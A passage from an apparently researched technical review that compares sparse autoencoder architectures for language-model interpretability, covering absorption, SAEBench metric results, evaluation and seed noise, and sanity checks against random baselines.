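On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Matryoshka explained slightly less variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues used the same data order and hyperparameters for Matryoshka and the SAEs they compared it with, so the gap is good evidence that the nested loss itself reduces absorption. However, the absorption measure covers only first letters.

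*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### Where the designs coincide

Gated and JumpReLU look quite different on paper, but their encoders are the same. A Gated latent fires when $w_i \cdot x + b_i^{gate} > 0$, and its strength is $z_i = \rho_i\, w_i \cdot x + b_i^{mag}$. Multiplying the firing condition by $\rho_i$ and adding $b_i^{mag} - \rho_i b_i^{gate}$ to both sides turns it into

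$$z_i > b_i^{mag} - \rho_i\, b_i^{gate}$$

This is the JumpReLU rule, with the right-hand side as the threshold $\theta_i$. (If that threshold is negative, the latent is an ordinary ReLU.) The equivalence depends on the gate and the strength sharing the direction $w_i$. Giving them separate directions made results slightly worse in the Gated experiments. Since the two designs can represent the same encoders, JumpReLU's advantage over Gated on Gemma 2 9B must come from training.

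Some differences between designs can be removed after training. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold is sometimes better than training it with a penalty strong enough to give the same L0. The Gated paper mentions that pruning weakly active latents might similarly close part of the gap between ReLU-L1 and Gated. Comparisons that use ReLU-L1 SAEs without these adjustments may therefore understate how well the design can perform.

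The six architectures differ along three lines:

| Architecture | What selects the active latents | Penalty on activation size | Prefixes must reconstruct alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU-L1 | Pre-activation above zero | Yes | No |
| Gated | Learned gate for each latent | On the gate only | No |
| TopK | $k$ largest per token | No | No |
| JumpReLU | Learned threshold for each latent | No | No |
| BatchTopK | $n \times k$ largest per batch, then one global threshold | No | No |
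| Matryoshka | Usually as in BatchTopK | No | Yes |

Some pairs of architectures differ in only one of these respects. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in selection, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka only in the prefixes. ReLU-L1 and TopK differ in both the selection rule and the size penalty, and usually in the treatment of dead latents and the starting weights as well. If TopK scores higher than ReLU-L1, we can't tell from the score alone which change was responsible.

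## How the architectures score when trained side by side

Most of the scores so far come from the papers that introduced each design, and they are hard to compare across papers. Shi and colleagues point out that the Gated and TopK papers matched dictionary sizes, measured fidelity and handled dead latents differently. A fairer test is to train every design on the same data with the same recipe. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven architectures and scored them on eight metrics.

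### One recipe and one run per setting

The seven architectures are the six main ones and P-annealing, a ReLU design whose penalty shifts gradually from L1 towards L0 during training. Karvonen and colleagues trained each at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and aimed for six values of L0, from 20 to 640. The activations came from a middle layer in each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same batch size and learning rate.

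Designs without a fixed $k$ only approximate these targets, and some ReLU-L1 SAEs were far from all of them, including one with an L0 of 1,272. These designs' scores only make sense as curves plotted against L0. The most important range is an L0 of 20 to 200, where earlier work had found the most interpretable latents.

Karvonen and colleagues don't state how many training seeds they used, but the size of their collection implies one per combination of settings. Two models, three widths, seven architectures and six sparsity levels make 252 combinations, and they trained "over 200 SAEs". The 2019 study of image models had 50 runs per combination. With only one run, we can't measure how much an SAE's scores would have changed under a different seed.

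The sweep over sparsity makes up for this a little. If two architectures were equally good and the luck of each run were independent, one would still lead at all six sparsity levels about 3% of the time (2 in 64), so a consistent lead is some evidence of a real difference. A lead at only one or two levels is very weak evidence. The luck may not be independent, though, if the runs started from the same random weights.

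Karvonen and colleagues trained all seven architectures with the same settings to make the comparison direct. A design that happens to suit the shared learning rate of 0.0003 therefore has an advantage over one that needs a different rate, and the comparison doesn't show how each design would perform at its own best settings.

### What the eight metrics measure

- Loss recovered is the scale from the Gated experiments, on which 0% is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros.
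- For automated interpretability, GPT-4o mini reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 unlabelled passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
- Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a review's sentiment or a text's language. In the main version, called 1-sparse probing, a classifier has to do each task with the single most relevant latent.
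- The absorption metric extends the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues. It measures how much of the first-letter information sits in latents other than the main ones for that letter, and it counts partial absorption too.
- RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone. A good SAE lets researchers make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French.
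- For unlearning, the researchers force latents that fire on dangerous biology text to negative values. They measure how far accuracy on biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, for instance only male professors and female nurses. The researchers switch off the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and measure how much better the classifier gets at recognizing the profession.
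- For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they switch off the 20 latents most relevant to one class. The score is high if the classifier for that class gets much worse and the classifiers for other classes don't.

The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that switching off the latents achieves. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 95%, and switching off the latents brings the biased one to 74%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

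Karvonen and colleagues refuse to merge the eight metrics into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. (An audit of the suite, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using SCR and TPP at all.) On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, the results look like this:

| Metric | Leader in the usual L0 range | Position of ReLU-L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK, below an L0 of 100 | Last |
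| Automated interpretability | Matryoshka and BatchTopK about level near the top | Not clearly behind |
| Sparse probing | Matryoshka, narrowly | Best of all above an L0 of 200 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | Last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Last |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Last |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Last |
| Unlearning | None named | Comparable to the others |

ReLU-L1 trails on five of the eight metrics, and Matryoshka leads on five. Four of those are the same metrics.

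### Reconstruction

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovers the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and finally ReLU-L1. Between 100 and 500, most of the architectures recover about the same amount, but P-annealing and ReLU-L1 still recover less.

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) rescored the ReLU-L1, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs from this collection in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. The table below shows how large the gaps are. "Error" is the squared reconstruction error, in units that differ between the two language models. "Loss increase" is how much the language model's prediction loss rises when it runs on the reconstruction.

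| Model and width | Architecture | L0 | Error | Loss increase | Latents that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 4,000 | ReLU-L1 | 79 | 3.04 | 0.526 | 76% |
| | JumpReLU | 75 | 1.98 | 0.221 | 88% |
| | TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 0.222 | 100% |
| Pythia-160M, 65,000 | ReLU-L1 | 59 | 2.68 | 0.341 | 67% |
| | JumpReLU | 36 | 2.15 | 0.241 | 27% |
| | TopK | 40 | 1.82 | 0.170 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4,000 | ReLU-L1 | 85 | 2.55 | 0.469 | 79% |
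| | JumpReLU | 84 | 2.00 | 0.188 | 100% |
| | TopK | 80 | 2.07 | 0.219 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | ReLU-L1 | 127 | 1.66 | 0.156 | 72% |
| | JumpReLU | 86 | 1.42 | 0.094 | 67% |
| | TopK | 80 | 1.42 | 0.094 | 90% |

In the first group, where L0 nearly matches, ReLU-L1 has 59% more error than TopK and degrades the language model's predictions more than twice as much. In the last group, ReLU-L1 has the highest error even though it uses 127 latents per token, compared with 80 for TopK. The extra latents should help ReLU-L1, so the mismatch in L0 makes the gap look smaller than it is.

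The difference between JumpReLU and TopK is much less stable. On Gemma-2-2B the two are about level. On Pythia-160M TopK reconstructs better at every width until L0 gets very high, and its lead grows with dictionary size. With 65,000 latents and an L0 of about 20, JumpReLU has 14% more error than TopK, but only 22% of its latents ever fire, compared with 90% of TopK's. TopK training includes an auxiliary term to revive dead latents, and the original JumpReLU loss doesn't. The gap may be due more to how well this recipe trains JumpReLU on a small model than to thresholds themselves.

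Some of the convergence at higher L0 comes from the scale of the loss recovered metric. Yin and colleagues' figures imply that replacing the activation with zeros raises Gemma-2-2B's loss by about 9.4, so one percentage point of loss recovered is worth about 0.094. In the last group of the table, ReLU-L1 recovers 98.4% of the loss and the other two recover 99.0%, which means that ReLU-L1's reconstruction adds two-thirds more loss than theirs. Rounding hides further differences, because the benchmark runs Gemma-2-2B in low-precision arithmetic and the loss changes in steps of 1/64. At an L0 of 640, the largest TopK SAE raises the loss by only one step.

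Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effects of ReLU-L1's design from those of its training. They took a ReLU-L1 SAE with an error of 2.60 and trained it on another 20 million tokens, replacing the L1 penalty with a target for L0. The error fell only to 2.54. They then repeated the run but let the SAE learn the shape of its nonlinearity, which added 20 parameters, and the error fell to 1.69 at the same L0. The learned curve rose steeply near zero, much like JumpReLU's threshold.

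The additional training was only 4% as long as the original, so ReLU might have improved further with more time. But the learned nonlinearity removed about a third of the error in the same amount of additional training, which supports the reasoning behind Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in artificial data with 3,072 known directions. ReLU and TopK SAEs learned equally accurate dictionaries, but ReLU SAEs explained 66% of the variance and TopK SAEs explained 81%. Keeping the dictionaries but recomputing the best activations for each input raised these figures to 89% and 92%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs less accurately than another because of its encoder, even if both have found the same directions.

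### Absorption, probing and disentanglement

Matryoshka SAEs rank fifth of seven on reconstruction at low L0 and first on most of the metrics that involve known concepts. Karvonen and colleagues report that they beat other designs by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Probing scores fall within a narrow range for all the architectures. In a post also called *SAEBench*, updated in 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) add that TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-annealing are often hard to tell apart on the benchmark. Those five were designed mainly to improve reconstruction.

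The paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs reports the same pattern. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,000 latents, at L0 values from 20 to 320. Besides reducing absorption tenfold relative to BatchTopK, these SAEs scored clearly higher on SCR and TPP than any of the six other architectures. On sparse probing, they beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level and all the others at low L0. Their reconstructions explained less variance than BatchTopK's, but at larger L0 the language model predicted text about as well with either.

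Bussmann and colleagues also tested how much the latents overlap by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder vectors of the first, to see how well a few shared components could rebuild them. At the largest width, these components explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's decoder vectors and 42% in Matryoshka's, so Matryoshka's latents share less with one another. This test doesn't rely on first letters or labelled concepts.

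The two papers' results are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Bussmann and colleagues took their six baselines from the SAEBench collection and used its metrics, and the papers share two authors. If a baseline had an unlucky training run, it would affect the results in both papers.

The variations that Bussmann and colleagues tried on their own design provide better evidence. A BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with a single prefix that contains every latent, so the design can be changed gradually from one to the other. With three prefixes instead of five, the SAE recovered more loss but did worse on absorption and SCR. With ten, absorption improved slightly and loss recovered got much worse. Giving more weight to the full dictionary's reconstruction also brought the prediction loss close to BatchTopK's, but again worsened absorption and SCR. Seed variation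 could explain one good absorption score, but is unlikely to explain such an orderly trade-off.

Tuning was also unequal. Matryoshka shared the baselines' general settings, but Bussmann and colleagues chose its number of prefixes, their weights and their cutoffs after looking at the benchmark's metrics on the same layer. They did not tune the baselines this way. Picking the best of a handful of versions will have improved Matryoshka's results somewhat, but probably not enough to explain so large a fall in absorption.

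The training recipe can change how architectures rank, as it did in SAEBench. In the first release, in December 2024, ReLU-L1 SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues warned that by adopting the newer designs to improve reconstruction, researchers had made absorption significantly worse. They then retrained the ReLU-L1 SAEs with an improved recipe from Anthropic, and ReLU-L1 had the most absorption of all. They believe the original ReLU-L1 SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead. The first comparison was also uneven because the JumpReLU SAEs came from Gemma Scope, which had used different data and much longer training.

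In this case, changing the training recipe moved an architecture from one end of a ranking to the other. Karvonen and colleagues noticed because they retrained a baseline, which few researchers proposing a new architecture have a reason to do.

Matryoshka's lead often disappears above an L0 of 200, where the largest ReLU-L1 SAEs have the best 1-sparse probing scores of any design. The lead is clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries, because the other designs tend to score worse on absorption and SCR as their dictionaries grow.

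On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka has no advantage on SCR, and absorption, sparse probing and TPP also show quite different patterns from those on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the small model represents concepts such as professions and spelling too weakly for these metrics to work. This is plausible, since the ranking by reconstruction was similar for both models. But they chose to focus on Gemma-2-2B after seeing both sets of results, and Matryoshka's benefit may instead depend on the model. Two models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

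### Which gaps recur in other comparisons

A gap between architectures that reappears with other data, another training recipe or another team is stronger evidence than a large gap in one benchmark. There are fewer such independent comparisons than the number of papers suggests. Yin and colleagues rescored SAEBench's own SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues trained new ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and the larger Qwen3-8B. They set a target L0 of 80 or 160 for every design except ReLU, for which they tried six penalty strengths. But they used the same batch size, warm-up schedule and number of tokens as SAEBench, so a design that does badly because of this recipe will do badly in both studies.

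Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, offer a more independent check. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on DINOv3, a model that turns patches of an image into vectors. All their SAEs used the nested Matryoshka loss, so the comparison covers only the rule for selecting active latents:

| Selection rule | L0 | Variance explained | Change in the image model's predictions | Dead latents |
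|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong penalty | 7 | 40% | 2.87 | 6,331 |
| ReLU, weak penalty | 151 | 78% | 0.24 | 2,773 |
| TopK | 16 | 68% | 0.34 | 529 |
| BatchTopK | 16 | 68% | 0.35 | 230 |
| TopK | 32 | 74% | 0.21 | 472 |
| BatchTopK | 32 | 74% | 0.22 | 191 |

The fourth column gives the KL divergence between the image model's predictions with and without the SAE, so lower is better. TopK and BatchTopK have almost the same L0 and tie on variance and KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each SAE preserved which patches are similar to one another. BatchTopK scored higher than TopK at an L0 of 16 (0.64 against 0.59) but much lower at 32 (0.52 against 0.69). With one run of each, this reversal looks more like noise than a property of the designs.

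The comparison is not fair to ReLU, because it was tested at only two penalty strengths, which put its L0 either far below or far above that of the others. Still, ReLU with the weak penalty changed the image model's predictions slightly more than TopK with k = 32 did, despite having almost five times as many active latents.

The most consistent difference between the architectures is that ReLU-L1 reconstructs worse than the others. The Gated and TopK papers reported this gap, SAEBench found it on two language models, and Yin and colleagues' figures show it at all three widths. The result on images is in the same direction. The gap is large, and the experiment with the learned nonlinearity links it to the design. However, ReLU-L1 is competitive on unlearning and scores best on one kind of probing.

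The ranking of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated changes from one comparison to another. BatchTopK beat TopK in its original paper and again in SAEBench, but not on images. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B, scored about the same on Gemma-2-2B and did worse on Pythia-160M, especially at the largest width, where most of its latents were dead. A published ranking of these four could easily reflect which design best suited that study's training recipe.

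Matryoshka's low absorption falls between these cases. The gap is the largest in any of these comparisons, the nested loss predicts it, and it changes in step with the number of prefixes. But the large-scale evidence comes from one layer of one language model and one set of baselines. On small models of chess and Othello, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear difference between Matryoshka and the other designs. The evidence for Matryoshka's lead on SCR is weaker still, because the lead did not appear on the second model tested. Choi and colleagues included Matryoshka in a comparison at matched widths and sparsity levels on two vision models and two language models, but they mainly measured how well dictionaries from different seeds agree rather than benchmark scores.

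## How large a score difference must be to mean anything

Scoring an SAE involves random choices, such as which latents to test and how to train a classifier on them, so the same SAE gets a slightly different score each time (evaluation noise). Training with a different seed may also produce a better or worse SAE. A score difference between two architectures is evidence about the architectures only if it is larger than these two sources of randomness would produce.

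SAEBench's own collection can't show how much training seeds matter, because it has only one SAE per combination of settings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) confirms that count.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

David Chanin, the lead author of the absorption paper and a co-author of SAEBench, audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is evaluation noise.

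The audit left out absorption and unlearning. It added sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation. These are some of the results, where "20 latents" means that the evaluation switched off 20 latents:

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
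| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is the gap that two SAEs need, with one scoring each, before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the calculation uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose cutoff is 2.78:

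$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

With a perfectly known standard deviation, the multiplier would be 2.77.

If one SAE beats another by 0.005 on sae-probes with five latents, the lead could easily be noise, because the smallest reliable gap is 0.008. The problem is much worse on TPP. With 20 latents, the SAE scored 0.045 on average and the smallest reliable gap is 0.063, so another SAE would have to score about 0.108, more than twice as much, to be reliably better.

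Averaging helps. If we score each SAE $S$ times and compare the averages, the formula becomes

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives a threshold of about 2.3 standard deviations for three scorings and 1.5 for five. The audit prints 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from its own formula. Using 1.96, the cutoff for a perfectly known standard deviation, would give 1.6 for three scorings, but it would give 1.2 for five. On sae-probes with five latents and three scorings, for example, a gap of 0.004 would pass the printed threshold but fail the correct one.

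Even the correct thresholds may not fit a particular SAE, because the noise varies between SAEs. Chanin estimates that it differs by up to a factor of two, but the audit's tables show larger differences. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. The thresholds also apply to only one comparison at a time. Seven architectures make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, about one pair would pass the 95% test by chance.

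RAVEL's score is stable partly because it averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. Each part varied by almost 0.02 between scorings, but in opposite directions, so the average hardly changed. A paper that reports only one part has far noisier results than the table suggests.

### Training again with a new seed

Scoring the same SAE again and again doesn't reduce the luck of its training run. If we train one SAE per architecture and score each one $S$ times, the variance of the gap between their average scores is

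$$2\left(\sigma_{train}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{score}^2}{S}\right)$$

Only the right-hand term shrinks as $S$ grows. Reducing the other term requires more trained SAEs.

To measure the effect of training seeds, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, on 300 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. The variants differed only in the number of nested prefixes drawn at random in each training step, which ranged from one to four. Scoring nine snapshots from each of the 12 training runs gave 108 scores per metric.

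The audit splits the spread in these scores into variance shares for the variant, the training seed and the snapshot. The right-hand column below leaves out the snapshots and recalculates the variant's share, because the 2019 study scored only finished models:

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot | Variant's share without snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that ever fire | 78% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
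| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% | 100% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% | 77% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 25% | 9% | 66% | 74% |
| RAVEL, overall score | 25% | 26% | 49% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% | 59% |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15% | 68% | 17% | 18% |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5% | 15% | 80% | 25% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% | 7% |

The variant accounted for more than 20% of the total on only seven of the 34 metrics. Simulated noise reached that level in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Five of the seven metrics are in the table. The other two, squared error and cosine similarity, measure much the same thing as explained variance.

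The simulation treated all the scores as independent, but the nine snapshots of one run share a seed, which matters for RAVEL. With three seeds per variant, the variant would account for about a quarter of the variance in the right-hand column by chance alone. RAVEL's share is higher, at 49%, but a standard F-test on its published shares gives a p-value of roughly 0.1, so its signal isn't clearly above chance. The same test does support a signal in both versions of sae-probes.

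For SCR with 20 latents and ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the variant's share is no larger than we would expect by chance. On nine of the 34 metrics, including 1-sparse probing, a different variant was best with each seed. That is fewer than the roughly 13 we would expect if every winner were random. More informatively, the same variant was best with all three seeds on another nine metrics, compared with about two expected by chance. But that variant differed among the nine metrics. Explained variance was best with one prefix per step, and sae-probes with five latents was best with two.

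This is the closest anyone has come to repeating the 2019 variance calculation with SAEs, but it compares settings within one architecture. Its results are therefore comparable to the 2019 figure of 22% for regularization strength, not the 37% for the objective. The number of prefixes mattered far more than the seed for reconstruction but far less than the seed for 1-sparse probing, so which matters more depends almost entirely on the metric. Three seeds are very few for estimating a variance, so the individual percentages are rough.

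### Comparing architectures with seed variation

Chanin also trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels each, on 1.5 billion tokens, with only one seed for each of the four SAEs. The metrics gave broadly similar rankings of these very different SAEs. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. SAEBench can therefore detect large differences between SAEs, but is less reliable for small ones.

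Reconstruction error separated the four SAEs best, with a spread between them 14 times as large as the jitter from one snapshot to the next. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, about 4 for ordinary 1-sparse probing and under 2 for automated interpretability. These ratios don't include variation between training seeds, because the audit used only one. Chanin judged that more seeds would take too much compute, though two more would have taken about 96 hours on one graphics processor, compared with at least 500 for scoring all the snapshots in the audit. Scoring only the finished SAEs would have freed more than enough time to train them.

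Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published the missing comparison for one pair of architectures, although it wasn't the aim of their paper. They report BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at an L0 of 160, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

| Model and layer | Metric | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.704 ± 0.031 |
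| | RAVEL | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.722 ± 0.046 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.806 ± 0.032 | 0.813 ± 0.028 |
| | RAVEL | 0.512 ± 0.011 | 0.511 ± 0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.766 ± 0.039 | 0.798 ± 0.034 |
| | RAVEL | 0.533 ± 0.015 | 0.527 ± 0.012 |

Every gap between the two architectures is smaller than the standard deviation of either one. The largest is 0.032, on Llama-3-8B, where averages over three seeds would need to differ by about 0.08 to be meaningful. Explained variance was the same for both architectures to three decimal places in all three settings. Korznikov and colleagues don't say whether the seeds changed the training or only the scoring, but the scores vary much more than they do when a single SAE is rescored, which suggests that they retrained the SAEs.

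Between BatchTopK and JumpReLU, then, architecture matters less than the seed on every score with a measurable spread. But these are the two designs we would most expect to tie, since a trained BatchTopK SAE runs as a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold. The result doesn't carry over to ReLU-L1 or Matryoshka.

The comparison of training budgets by Ghosh and colleagues shows that some metrics respond only weakly even to a hundredfold cut in training data. Scores for 1-sparse probing stayed close and were sometimes better with less data. TPP hardly changed, absorption was often better with less data, and unlearning varied widely in no consistent direction. The smaller runs may have been about as good for these purposes, but they shared few features with the full runs, and these scores alone would not have shown that.

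### Agreement with known features

Even a perfectly repeatable metric can measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five architectures on artificial activations built from known directions. Chanin could then measure how closely each SAE's decoder vectors matched the true features. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measurement.

Sparse probing with 16 latents did fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the type of task. But it was less useful for distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. On the simplest tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

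TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with SAE quality at its standard setting of 10 latents. It was better at tracking features that the SAEs were too small to contain than features they should have learned. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents, but −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower with 500. Even with 10 latents, a perfect SAE built directly from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR.

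TPP and SCR scores also fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, at least with 500 latents. With 20 latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs and rose slightly for the sparser Matryoshka SAE. Chanin assumes that training improves an SAE, and so treats a falling score as a sign of a bad metric. That assumption is reasonable for reconstruction, but it isn't certain for separating concepts. Absorption might increase as an SAE learns more specific latents, which would actually make the SAE worse at removing a concept.

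SCR and TPP do better in another of the audit's tests, which shuffles an SAE's decoder vectors. This ruins the SAE, because every latent then adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004 and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed the same within noise, since they use only the encoder. The audit's most reliable metric is one of these three, so it cannot detect a useless decoder.

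Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP. This advice is well supported for TPP, which is noisy at small numbers of latents, declines with training at large ones and has no correlation with the true features at its standard setting. The advice seems too sweeping for SCR, whose correlation with the true features was positive up to 20 latents, the number SAEBench used to compare architectures. But with 10 latents, that correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three altered versions of the artificial data, though each had only five trained SAEs. SCR scores on real activations also depended heavily on the training seed, so a single score per architecture is weak evidence at any setting.

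### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test a metric is to give it an SAE that can't have learned much. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part fixed at random values. In one version they froze the decoder vectors, in another they froze the encoder vectors, and in a third they let the decoder vectors move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages were:

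| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the SAE with the restricted decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs and that current metrics can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs.

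It is too strong to say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline does well on everything, and the headline comparison takes its probing score from the frozen decoder and its RAVEL score from the restricted one. In significance tests over three seeds, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds, the tests may have missed real differences in some of the other comparisons.

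The restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds, because every latent can move a long way towards a useful feature. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of these activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and it lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.681.

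Probing ignores the decoder, and the frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder, so its good probing score is less surprising. When Chanin randomized both the encoder and the decoder and matched the L0 of the original SAE, all six metrics dropped clearly. Sparse probing with five latents fell from 0.858 to 0.744, automated interpretability from 0.790 to 0.694, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.291. The metrics can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one, but even the random one scores high on probing.

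On 1-sparse probing, a fully trained BatchTopK SAE beat one with random decoder directions by only 0.029. If replacing the whole learned decoder lowers the score so little, we shouldn't expect the metric to show which of two good decoders is better. Explained variance fell by 0.282 with random directions, which leaves much more room to distinguish between architectures.

Results from other fields also depend on the metric. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, compared SAE features with random directions and individual neurons. It tested each one on passages written to match a different feature's name. SAE features reached 2–4% accuracy, as specific features should. Random directions and neurons reached 36–66% because they are active on almost any text. The random directions had no sparsity constraint beyond a ReLU, so some of the SAE features' advantage comes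 from sparsity rather than learning.

*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a model trained on disease histories and compared an SAE with random directions on which it imposed sparsity. The random directions scored 0.220 on a measure of how well explicit rules could recover the features, while the SAE scored 0.699. But the random directions beat the SAE on some measures of how strongly features were associated with particular contexts. Applying a threshold to the model's own coordinates beat the SAE on rule recovery, with a score of 0.751, but reconstructed the model's activity badly.

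### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a metric that detects learned features should give much lower scores to SAEs trained on it.

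Automated interpretability scores were often similar for trained models and models with random weights, especially the larger ones. Both scored far above a control in which each word was replaced with newly drawn random noise. Explained variance was also often similar between trained and random models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data didn't change the pattern.

The replies mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance for SAEs. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that an SAE for a random model can still learn latents that fire on a single token, because a random model gives each token a consistent vector. Such latents are the easiest to describe, since "fires on this word" predicts their activity almost perfectly. Other comments blamed the evaluation method and recalled that Bricken and colleagues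 had run a similar test on a one-layer model in 2023. They also found many single-token latents and could make little sense of the rest.

Heap and colleagues have evidence for the same explanation. They measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens but still had a description that fitted. In random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score is poor evidence that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

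An architecture that produces more single-token latents could score higher on automated interpretability without being better at finding the concepts a model uses, and running more seeds wouldn't fix this. Reporting the spread over tokens next to the score would help to expose the problem.

### Which rankings survive

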